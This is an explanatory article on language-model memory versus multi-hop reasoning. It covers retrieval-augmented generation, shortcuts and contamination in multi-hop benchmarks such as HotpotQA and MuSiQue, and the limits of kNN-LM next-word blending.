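# Memory versus reasoning in language models: can retrieved facts replace multi-hop inference?

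## What factual recall and multi-hop inference are

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the words before it. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the words that actually come next in a very large body of text receive high probability.

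Facts end up in a language model's weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. A model trained on many sentences about the film *Jaws* will give "Spielberg" a high probability after "The director of *Jaws* is Steven". The facts a model can produce from its weights alone are its parametric knowledge. A closed-book test measures only this knowledge, because the model has no other text to consult.

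Parametric knowledge is hard to inspect and change. An external store avoids both problems because it is text or data outside the weights, which the model can consult when answering and an editor can read, correct or replace. Retrieval means finding the items in the store that best match a query. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, turned each passage and each question into a vector, and gave a language model the question together with the passages whose vectors best matched the question's vector. In RAG as most people now use the term, a system places the retrieved passages in the prompt, and a model called the reader answers from them.

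On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system got 44.5% exactly right, against 34.5% for a far larger model that answered without retrieval. The system still got 11.8% right when no retrieved passage contained the answer. A model that retrieves text also draws on facts stored in its weights, so almost every result on retrieval reflects both sources.

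### Hops, bridge entities and written steps

Answering the question "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" takes two facts, that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in Cincinnati. If the store holds each fact in a separate short passage, the passage about the film names the director but not his birthplace. A search that compares passages with the wording of the question is unlikely to return the birthplace passage, because it does not mention *Jaws*.

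A hop is a step from a known item to a new one using a single fact, such as from *Jaws* to Spielberg or from Spielberg to Cincinnati. "Who directed *Jaws*?" is a single-hop question. A multi-hop question requires combining two or more facts, as in "Where was the director of *Jaws* born?" Spielberg, whom that question doesn't name, is the bridge entity, the item that links the fact about the film to the fact about the birthplace. The term "bridge entity" comes from *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018), a benchmark of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. In a similar example from that paper, finding out when the singer of Radiohead was born requires first working out that the singer is Thom Yorke.

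Some multi-hop questions have no bridge. "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?", also from Yang and colleagues, names both people, so a search for either one can start immediately. Longer questions can branch and rejoin. *MuSiQue* (2021), a benchmark of two- to four-hop questions, represents each question as a graph of single-hop questions, some of which depend on the answers to others. The *Jaws* question is the simplest such graph, a chain of two single-hop questions.

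Researchers count hops in different ways. Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, counts the pieces of context that a question requires. By this count, the *Jaws* question has two hops if the film and the birthplace appear in separate passages, and one hop if a single biography covers both. Counting facts gives two hops in either case, which separates the difficulty of the inference from how the text is divided.

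A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Users of earlier models had to ask for one, by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding "Let's think step by step". Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain before each final response. In the *Jaws* question, once the model has written "The director of *Jaws* is Steven Spielberg", it can use that sentence to predict the next words, and only a single-hop question about Spielberg remains. In latent reasoning, the network combines the facts internally without writing any steps, so it has to get from *Jaws* to Cincinnati within the computation that produces the answer.

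### What "memory" can mean

People use the word "memory" for at least three abilities of these systems, and much disagreement about retrieval comes from sliding between them.

A model can match a familiar pattern without recalling any particular fact. For example, it can label a film review as negative because the review resembles other negative reviews. Pattern matching can also mislead a model. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on well-known logic puzzles with slightly changed wording, and the models tended to repeat the solution they had learned for the original. Pattern matching can even yield "Cincinnati" for the *Jaws* question, if the film, its director and his birthplace often appeared close together in the training text. That would be a shortcut, because the model would reach the right answer without making all the hops.

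A factual recall question, such as "Who directed *Jaws*?", asks for a fact that some sentence states. The system has to produce the answer from the weights or find it in the store. For closed-book answers, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates two causes of failure: the weights may not encode the fact, or they may encode it but the model fails to recall it. Letting reasoning models think before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not give directly, compared with under 20% of the facts that they did not encode.

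Deriving an unstated fact takes a further step. Neither passage in the example store links *Jaws* to Cincinnati, so the reader has to make the link. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated this step by training a small network from scratch on invented entities and relations, so it couldn't draw on ordinary text. The network saw every individual fact, plus a sample of two-hop combinations built from only some of those facts. It then answered new combinations correctly when the second fact had appeared in training combinations. When it had seen the second fact only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued, even though the network had learned each fact.

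Recall and inference are less distinct inside a large model than these definitions suggest. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether the two rely on separate parts of the network. They do overlap in behaviour. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took models whose written reasoning can be switched on or off and gave them mostly single-hop questions, which have nothing to decompose. Reasoning still raised the share of correct answers. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. Replacing the reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length raised one model's accuracy on a hard fact benchmark from 0.206 to 0.262. A larger part came from the model writing down related facts, which made the right answer easier to produce.

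### A simple model of two-hop accuracy

A small formula helps to keep these abilities apart. Let p1 be the chance that a system has the first fact, p2 the chance that it has the second, and c the chance that it combines them correctly once it has both. Then

two-hop accuracy ≈ p1 × p2 × c

Suppose that retrieval lifts the chance of having any one fact from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Kind of question | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain |
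|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Two hops, c = 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | +0.56 |
| Two hops, c = 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.49 | +0.34 |

If the model always combines facts correctly, retrieval helps two-hop questions more than one-hop questions because it makes both needed facts more likely to be available. If combining succeeds six times in ten, retrieval still more than triples two-hop accuracy, but the system gets about half the questions wrong, and even a perfect store would raise accuracy only to 0.6. Retrieval can therefore improve a system's results on a multi-hop test without replacing inference. The ratio between accuracy with and without retrieval is the same in both two-hop rows because c cancels out, so a large relative gain on a multi-hop benchmark does not show how well the model combines facts.

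Better retrieval also makes combining facts more valuable. Raising c from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.10 to two-hop accuracy when each fact is available half the time, and 0.32 when each is available nine times in ten. Current models show the same pattern. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop questions with four answer options each, and splits every question into its single-hop parts. When models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all four parts right separately, they still answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought. Writing one out added 21.9 points, but it added nothing when the models had missed three of the four parts. The 60% is a rough estimate of c, since some of those right answers were lucky guesses.

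In artificial settings, c can fall close to zero. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested models on questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" about a set of 100,000 individuals. For a held-out group of these individuals, models that could separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday almost always failed to answer the two-hop question.

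Another way to estimate c is oracle retrieval, in which the experimenter supplies the needed passages and so pushes p1 and p2 towards 1. Zhang did this with a GPT-3.5 model, now long out of date, on 100 questions from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. Accuracy was 40% with no passages and 83% with exactly the right ones, which gives a c of about 0.83 under the formula. But Zhang gives human accuracy on the same benchmark as 83.6%, so flawed questions may explain as many of the model's errors as failed inference does.

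Each p depends on both finding the right passage and extracting the fact from it. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, examined failures hop by hop on three benchmarks. In nearly half of those failures, the system had retrieved the passage but could not extract the fact. As for finding the passages, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports results for 2,255 questions that need two to four facts each. The ten best matches included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

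Multiplying p1 by p2 as if they were independent is an idealisation, because the second hop depends on the first. A system that fails to identify Spielberg does not know whose birthplace to search for. *ERBench* (2024) tested models of that year on questions about films and their directors, and the models got the second hop right far more often when they had got the first one right. Obscurity also links the hops, because a little-known film tends to have a little-known director, and a model will often know both facts or neither. *PRISMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the dependence with the chain rule of probability, so the second factor is the chance that the second retrieval succeeds given that the first did. The chance of success over k hops simplifies to r to the power k only if every hop has the same conditional chance r. At r = 0.9, four hops succeed 66% of the time.

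If p2 is conditional on having the first fact, and c on having both, the product of p1, p2 and c is exact for every answer that the system reaches through the facts. It is still an idealisation to assume that one can change each probability without affecting the others. Extra passages in the prompt can raise p1 and p2 but distract the model and lower c. A chain of thought can raise all three, as the single-hop results of Gekhman and colleagues imply.

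### Two claims about retrieval

The strong claim is that retrieval helps with recall only. On this view, a store raises p1 and p2 in the formula but cannot improve c, which is a property of the model. One source of the claim is *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024), a study of language models that blend retrieved words into their predictions. Wider versions of the claim also cover mathematics, code and science questions. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the prevailing view as being that plain retrieval does little for such tasks, and sets out to overturn it.

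The rival claim is that earlier stores held the wrong things, and that a store with enough in it leaves little inference to do. Lyu and colleagues argue that stores such as Wikipedia are too narrow, and build one of 380 billion words from web pages, textbooks, papers and forums. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) stores records of how a model worked through other problems, so that a model can retrieve a method as well as a fact. Both groups test on exam and competition questions more than on questions that require chaining facts. *IndexRAG* (2026) is closest to the *Jaws* question, because it has a model combine passages in advance and add the resulting "bridging facts" to the store.

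When the store contains the sentence "The director of *Jaws* was born in Cincinnati", the two-hop question becomes a one-hop question, and accuracy in the worked example rises from 0.49 to 0.90. Something still had to combine the two facts, but only once, before anyone asked. The number of possible combinations partly limits how far this approach can go. If every entity has 20 facts that each lead to another entity, it has 20 one-hop answers, up to 400 two-hop answers and up to 8,000 three-hop answers. The rival claim can therefore hold only if the combinations people ask about are few enough to prepare in advance, or if a stored piece of reasoning carries over to questions its author never saw.

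## Whether multi-hop benchmarks really require several facts

Researchers test both claims mainly on three public question sets: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each was designed to contain questions that no single fact could answer. If a model can answer a question from one passage or from its weights, a higher score with retrieval is weak evidence about whether it can combine facts. Both happen often enough to affect how the scores should be interpreted.

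### Building the question sets

Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA from the links in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, using a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2017. Such a link usually marks a relation between the subjects of the two articles. Crowd workers read the opening paragraphs of two linked articles and wrote a question that needed both. One question was which team the most valuable player of the 2015 Diamond Head Classic plays for. The tournament's paragraph names Buddy Hield, and Hield's paragraph names the Sacramento Kings. For about a quarter of the questions, workers instead compared two items from the same list, such as two rock bands.

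HotpotQA questions are intended to take two hops. Yang and colleagues set aside 18,089 of the roughly 113,000 questions for training only, because the workers who wrote them tended to produce questions that needed just one paragraph. For testing, they kept only questions that their own model could not answer with confidence. In the distractor form of the test, the system receives the two paragraphs behind the question and eight distractors that a word-matching search returned for it. In the full-wiki form, the system has to search the opening paragraphs of more than five million Wikipedia articles.

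*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 two-hop and four-hop questions generated from templates. The dataset combines Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in the form "Abraham Lincoln, mother, Nancy Hanks Lincoln". Some questions join two such facts by one of 28 logical rules. For example, the rule that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather yields "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" A question about which of two films has the earlier-born director needs four facts, because the answer depends on two directors and two birth dates.

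MuSiQue combines existing single-hop questions into multi-hop ones. Two questions can be joined if the answer to one is a named person, place or thing that the other mentions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Crowd workers wrote the combined questions. Of the 24,814 questions, 16,899 have two hops, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four, and each comes with 20 paragraphs. The dataset also includes the single-hop parts of every question, so researchers can ask them separately.

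### Reaching the answer without every hop

Yang and colleagues sorted 100 of their test questions by hand and judged that 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. Within a year, two other groups reported much higher figures.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to read the question with one paragraph at a time. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and a score for how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. The program kept the answer from the paragraph with the lowest score, so the model could not carry a fact from one paragraph to another. It still scored 67 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for sharing words with the reference answer. The best published systems of the time scored about 70.

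One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. The question is meant to require the reserve's paragraph to identify the animal as the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied describes an animal, so a model can take "pygmy chimpanzee" from it without learning anything about the reserve. People can also answer such questions without both intended paragraphs. When Min and colleagues hid one of the two from human readers, the readers' F1 on 200 bridge questions fell only from 87 to 82.

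Min and colleagues then classified 100 bridge questions and found that only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 were easy because they had weak distractors, as in the bonobo case. In 26, part of the question was redundant. One asks which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures, but the company name is enough because the company has only one founder. Eight had the whole answer in one sentence, and four had faulty answers. The 27% has a margin of about nine points either way, far too small to explain the gap to the 6% that Yang and colleagues reported. Weak distractors do not explain it either, since 34 of the questions needed only one hop whatever the other paragraphs contained. The sample contained only bridge questions, and Min and colleagues were stricter about what counts as needing a second fact. Comparison questions were a better test of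 multi-hop reasoning, since the one-paragraph model did little better than chance on those that clearly required both paragraphs.

Harder distractors helped only partly. Min and colleagues picked new ones that were likely to mislead their model, and its F1 dropped from 67 to 47, but retraining on such distractors brought it back to 60. The one-paragraph model scored only 38 on the full-wiki form, but much of that drop came from failed searches. With 500 retrieved paragraphs it scored 39, and adding the two needed paragraphs to those 500 raised its score to 53, even though it still didn't combine facts from different paragraphs.

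In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scored each sentence separately against the question. It picked the sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for a random pick. One question asks for the head-office city of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to. The sentence "The Oberoi Group is a hotel company with its head office in Delhi" shares so many words with the question that a model can pick it without the fact linking the family to the company. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, so 57% somewhat overstates what single sentences can do. Chen and Durrett also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options. A model that saw only the question and the options got 68% right, and one that also read the paragraphs got 70%.

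Results from these restricted models show that shortcuts exist, but not how much a stronger model relies on them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that works on any model. For a question that needs two facts, the test runs the model twice, deleting a different one of the facts from the text each time, and keeps the answer the model gave with more confidence. The model never sees both facts together, so a right answer means it did not have to connect them. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. In their example, a question asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. A model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began, because the text mentions only one country with a date of independence.

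XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but by this test only 17.5 of those points came from connecting facts. A much simpler model scored lower overall but earned about as many points from connecting facts, so most of XLNet's apparent progress over it came from better use of shortcuts.

If a model already knows the deleted fact, it can connect that fact with the remaining one and answer correctly, but the test will still count the answer as disconnected. This weakness matters more today than it did in 2020.

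Shortcuts help most on long questions, as *MuSiQue* explains. Suppose a model completes any one hop with probability p, and can guess the last hop without the earlier answers with probability r. It completes all k hops with probability at most p to the power k, but the guess succeeds with probability r however long the question is. At p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the full chain works for at most 64% of two-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions, while guessing works for 50% of both, so guessing is better on the longer questions. Two models in *MuSiQue* fit this pattern. The one that worked through the parts in order fell from 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions to 28.1 on four-hop questions, while a model trained to answer directly stayed at about 42 throughout.

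When the four researchers who had devised the disconnected-reasoning test built MuSiQue, they therefore tried to make r small before anyone wrote a question. They blanked out the bridge entity in each later part ("Who succeeded ___?") and gave trained models the right paragraph among nine distractors. They dropped any part the models could still answer as too easy, and only 26.5% of the candidates survived. They also dropped first parts that a model could answer without a paragraph. They chose distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions in the pool, which makes the right paragraph harder to spot. They also kept the training questions from sharing any part, answer or paragraph with the test questions.

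They then ran the same restricted models on all three sets, with 20,000 training questions from each. The scores are answer F1:

| Condition | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model reading one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model reading only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model reading only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

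On 2WikiMultiHopQA a model could get half the available points without seeing the question. MuSiQue's builders tested its filters by removing them, and the filters clearly work. Without the blanking step, the one-paragraph score on MuSiQue rose from 32.0 to 59.2. With an ordinary random split between training and test questions, it rose to 85.1, and a model that saw only the paragraphs reached 69.5. The filters reduced the shortcuts but did not eliminate them, since 37.8 is still about three quarters of the 49.8 that the best full model scored on MuSiQue at the time.

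The restricted models were small and had trained on thousands of questions from the same benchmark they were tested on, so they could learn its patterns. Current models usually answer from instructions and at most a few examples, but shortcuts have not disappeared. When Zhang mixed the two needed HotpotQA passages with eight others, the GPT-3.5 model picked out both needed passages for 66% of questions but answered 73% correctly. It therefore answered at least some questions using only one needed passage or what it already knew.

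### Answers from memory

The three benchmarks are built from Wikipedia, which is standard training text for language models, and their questions and answers have been online for years. Overlap between test material and training text is called contamination. It can let a model answer a question from memory, without the retrieval and inference the question was meant to test.

The MuSiQue filter is meant to remove questions that need no text, but it can catch only those that its model, which dates from 2020, could answer. *Hi-Q* (2026), which proposes a way to refine search queries, includes closed-book scores for two later models on samples of 1,000 questions. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, gave exactly the right answer to 29.4% of questions on HotpotQA, 23.1% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 13.1% on MuSiQue. GPT-5, from August 2025, got 25.0% on MuSiQue. Its F1 there was 37.6, higher than the 32.0 that the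 restricted model of 2021 reached with a paragraph to read. Models released since then would probably score higher.

A closed-book score also understates how much memory contributes. It counts only the questions for which the model knows every fact, whereas a retrieval system benefits as soon as the model knows one. For two-hop questions, the formula from the first section with c = 1 implies that a model with a closed-book score of 25% knows each fact half the time, so it knows at least one of the two facts for 75% of the questions. For the *Jaws* question, a model that already knows the director can search for Spielberg's birthplace straight away, which turns a two-hop search into a one-hop search. *Hi-Q* reports that GPT-5 often did this when rewriting search queries, adding bridge entities that no search had returned.

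Memory can even replace search. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) compares small models trained to search. One of them made no searches on HotpotQA and answered entirely from its weights. Without a count of its searches, readers could mistake its score for that of a system that searched.

*WFM* (2026) offers a way to separate the contribution of retrieved text from that of the reader's own knowledge without removing retrieval. It scores a retrieval system in an open mode, where the reader may fill gaps from its own knowledge, and in a reject mode, where it should decline if the retrieved text is insufficient. From open to reject mode, accuracy fell from 89.6 to 84.3 on HotpotQA, from 90.2 to 82.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 69.8 to 52.6 on MuSiQue. The gap is widest on MuSiQue, where the search also missed needed passages most often. The gap is a rough measure because a reader in reject mode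 may decline even when the passages are sufficient, which widens it, or may still use its own knowledge, which narrows it.

Memory can also lower a score. Hield has left the Sacramento Kings, so a model with current knowledge of basketball would be marked wrong on the Diamond Head Classic question, which has a reference answer from 2017.

The training cutoff, the date after which a model's training text contains nothing, should affect closed-book scores if contamination matters. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, compared three models of the Qwen family on film and sports questions that other researchers had written in March 2024. The models had nothing to look up. "Fast-changing" marks questions whose answers change often, such as a director's latest film. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

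| Model | Training cutoff | Film, all | Film, fast-changing | Sports, all | Sports, fast-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4 | 5.4 | 16.2 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3 | 15.6 | 23.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 43.9 | 22.3 | 32.7 | 27.4 |

When Lin and colleagues asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models answered *Dune* (2021) and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024). Accuracy rises with each later training cutoff, and the relative gain is largest for the facts that change fastest, as one would expect from contamination.

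But the three models differ in more than their cutoff. They come from successive generations with different training data and methods, and the newest is less than half the size of the others. The newest model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, is 84 points higher than the oldest's, which implies that people would prefer its answer about 62% of the time. That is a real improvement. Lin and colleagues argue that general ability improved too little to explain the gains because the rating rose only 6.7%, but that percentage means little because such ratings have no natural zero. The October 2023 cutoff also falls five months before anyone wrote the questions, so the ten-point rise on film questions between the two older models can't come from having seen the newest facts. The questions aren't a multi-hop set either, since many ask for a single fact. The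 comparison supports contamination as one cause among several. To isolate the effect of the cutoff, someone would have to train the same model twice on text that ends at different dates.

### Controls for a convincing test

The easiest control is a closed-book run, in which a model answers the questions without the text. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents combine facts from long records, ran three models, including GPT-5.1, closed-book on all 1,604 of its questions and flagged any that at least two answered correctly. The evaluation set has 1,414 questions. A later model may know answers that these three did not, but running each new model closed-book on the final questions solves that problem. The closed-book run should let a reasoning model write out its steps, since reasoning helps models recall facts as well as combine them.

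A single-passage run tests for shortcuts by giving the model one needed passage at a time. *MuSiQue* adds a stricter test. It pairs each question with a second version of the text that lacks the answer to one part of the question, and a model earns points only if it recognises which version it can answer from. On this test, the one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 F1 to 2.3, and the best full model from 52.3 to 34.8. A model that already knows the missing fact may answer correctly from the incomplete text and lose the points, so this test also needs a closed-book run.

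An oracle run removes search failures, so any remaining errors come from extraction or inference. Asking each single-hop question separately, as Gu and colleagues did with *Omanic*, distinguishes extraction errors from inference errors.

None of these runs can stop a model from recalling a fact that it is supposed to read, because that requires facts the model hasn't seen before. Lin and colleagues generate questions from scientific papers published after the training cutoffs of the models they test. Their first release has 2,869 questions in three fields, from single-hop lookups to long chains. A program writes the questions, so the researchers can make a new set once newer models have trained on the old papers. Models can still recall some facts, because new papers mostly discuss methods and datasets that were already in the training data.

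A model cannot recall invented facts about invented things, but when a test alters facts about real things, the model may still recall the original ones. Zhang measured this effect on 100 two-hop science questions with eight options each. With true passages, the GPT-3.5 model chose the right option 97% of the time. When Zhang rewrote the passages to support a wrong option, the model chose that option in 75% of cases and the original, real-world answer in 20%. Such a test partly measures whether a model trusts the text over its own knowledge. Questions about invented people and places avoid this conflict, though text that a program generates from a few sentence patterns can bring back the shortcuts that the MuSiQue filters removed.

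## Blending retrieved words into next-word prediction

A system can look up which words followed similar passages in an external store and raise the probability of those words in the model's next prediction, without showing the model any of the retrieved text. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known system of this kind, the k-nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM), in *Generalization through Memorization*. Geng and colleagues tested kNN-LM in the study behind the claim that retrieval helps only with recall.

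### From stored passages to probabilities

To build the store, a program runs a trained language model once over a collection of text, without changing the model's weights. At each position, the model computes a hidden state, a vector that represents the text up to that point. The program saves each hidden state with the word that came next, so a collection of 103 million words yields 103 million entries.

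To predict the next word of a new text, the system computes the hidden state of that text and finds the k entries with the nearest hidden states (k was 1,024 in the original experiments). If d is the squared distance from the new text to an entry, the entry's weight is exp(−d) divided by the sum of exp(−d) over all k entries. The weights add up to 1, and near entries count for far more than distant ones. The store's probability for a word, p_kNN, is the total weight of the retrieved entries that have it as their next word. A word that follows none of them gets zero. The system then averages this probability with the model's own, p_LM:

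p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the store's prediction. Khandelwal and colleagues tried different values on held-out text and found that 0.25 worked best on Wikipedia articles. In one of their examples, the model has to predict the word after "as Micaela in Bizet's" in a text about a singer. The model alone gave the right word, "Carmen", a probability of 0.17. "Carmen" followed "Bizet's" in some of the nearest entries, so p_kNN was 0.62, and the weighted average at λ = 0.25 is 0.28.

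The same arithmetic can do harm. Suppose that the right word has a probability of 0.30 from the model but only 0.05 from the store, and that a wrong word has 0.25 and 0.45:

| Word | Model | Store | Average at λ = 0.1 | Average at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The right word leads the wrong one by 0.05 in the model's probabilities but trails it by 0.40 in the store's. The wrong word therefore becomes more probable in the blend once λ, the weight on the store, exceeds 1/9. The right word is still ahead by 0.005 at λ = 0.1 but behind by 0.04 at λ = 0.2.

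### Why prediction improves

Researchers usually judge a kNN-LM by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of the words that come next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Khandelwal and colleagues lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.65 to 16.12 by adding a store built from the model's own training text. In another test, they trained a model on 100 million word pieces of Wikipedia and gave it a store of three billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all three billion.

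Khandelwal and colleagues conjectured that language models are better at recognising similar contexts than at predicting the next word. A model may represent "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" almost identically without knowing which titles should follow, and the store then supplies the titles. They expected the benefit to be greatest for rare patterns such as names and facts.

Memorising the training text does not explain the improvement. When Khandelwal and colleagues trained a network until it had memorised its training text and averaged its predictions with the ordinary model's, perplexity fell by only 0.1, against 1.9 with the store. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, recovered about 55% of the store's gain without retrieval. They trained a second output layer, the part of the network that turns a hidden state into word probabilities,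 and averaged its predictions with the ordinary layer's. The second layer read the same hidden states that the store uses, which come from slightly earlier in the network than those the ordinary layer reads. Xu and colleagues also found that approximate search, which sometimes misses the true nearest entries, gave better results than exact search. They suggest that the imprecision prevents overfitting to the stored text.

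A kNN-LM can help a model recall a single fact when the wording changes, at least when the store contains that fact in nearly the same words. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, invented 500 villagers and trained GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, on sentences that named a villager, added an irrelevant detail and then named the villager's child. When the test sentences left out the detail, the model gave the children's names far too little probability, and adding a store raised that probability. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much stronger model, on similar material did not solve the problem.

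### Most predictions get worse

Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found that a store lowered overall perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, even though it raised the probability of the right word in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the other 58%.

The averaging formula explains how both can happen. At λ = 0.25, the worst case is that the store assigns the right word zero probability, which leaves the word with three quarters of the model's probability. Gains can be much larger. For one word in Khandelwal and colleagues' examples, the model's probability was 0.124 and the store's was 0.998, so the average is 0.34, or 2.8 times the model's figure. On the logarithmic scale that perplexity uses, this gain makes up for three and a half of the worst possible losses. In question answering, gains on other words can't make up for a loss in this way,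 because the answer depends on a few particular words.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the benefit carried over to generated text by having GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million weights, continue 5,000 Wikipedia extracts with and without a store. Automatic measures of quality showed no consistent difference. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the text written without the store 51% of the time. The store also became less useful as the text grew longer, because its probabilities spread over more words, and did so faster than the model's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's text drifts away from the human text in the store, which makes the nearest entries less relevant. The model made gross errors both with and without the store, such as placing a person born in 1584 in the year 1742, so a small difference in quality would have been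 hard to detect.

Rare words benefit least, contrary to what Khandelwal and colleagues expected. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) rearranged a standard collection of Wikipedia text to put more rare words in the test part, and sorted the test words by how often they occurred in the store. On average, the store gave the right word a lower probability than the model did unless the word occurred in the store about 100,000 times or more. "FreeBSD", an operating system, occurred six times, and the model gave it a probability of 0.32 while the store gave it 0.03. "Song" occurred 67,141 times, and the model gave it 0.42 while the store gave it 0.53.

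The search usually fails to find rare words. When a word occurred fewer than ten times, more than half of the searches returned no entry with that word among the 1,024 nearest. A rare word's few entries lie far apart, and their nearest neighbours are mostly entries for other words. Compressing the vectors makes a large store practical but distorts the entries for rare words most. Many answers to factual questions are names, so this weakness affects words that a question-answering system needs. It may be less severe than it looks, though, because Nishida and colleagues counted word pieces rather than whole words, and a rare name can consist of common pieces.

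A store can still help with sentences that contain rare words. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, gave models pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar and checked whether the grammatical one received the higher probability. On pairs that test relative clauses with rare words, a store raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 41% to 70%. With common words it rose from 89% to 95%, so the gap narrowed from 48 points to 25. The entries that helped had the same structure as the test sentence, while entries that resembled it only in meaning were mostly no better than having no store. These results don't contradict those of Nishida and colleagues, because a store can favour the right grammatical form around a rare word without supplying the word itself.

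### Better perplexity without better answers

Cheap models with good stores would be attractive if lower perplexity led to better answers. A developer could train a model on unrestricted or outdated text and attach newer or licensed text as a store. Geng and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 paper at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They used Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, open models with seven to eight billion weights each.

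They built two stores, one with 610 million word pieces of general text and the other with 200 million from about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. They chose λ from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 by perplexity and used that value for every task. The general store lowered Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74, and the mathematics store lowered it on textbooks from 7.90 to 7.23. Using the mathematics store on Wikipedia text or the general store on textbooks raised perplexity.

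Effects were small and mixed on the nine tests that Geng and colleagues call memory-intensive, which cover sentiment, topic and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). They describe the kNN-LM as ahead on eight of the nine, but that count is generous. With the general store, scores rose in about half of the 27 combinations of model and test and fell in more than a third. One of the largest gains, seven points for Llama 3 on an entailment test, amounts to four more correct answers, because the scores imply that the test had only 56 items.

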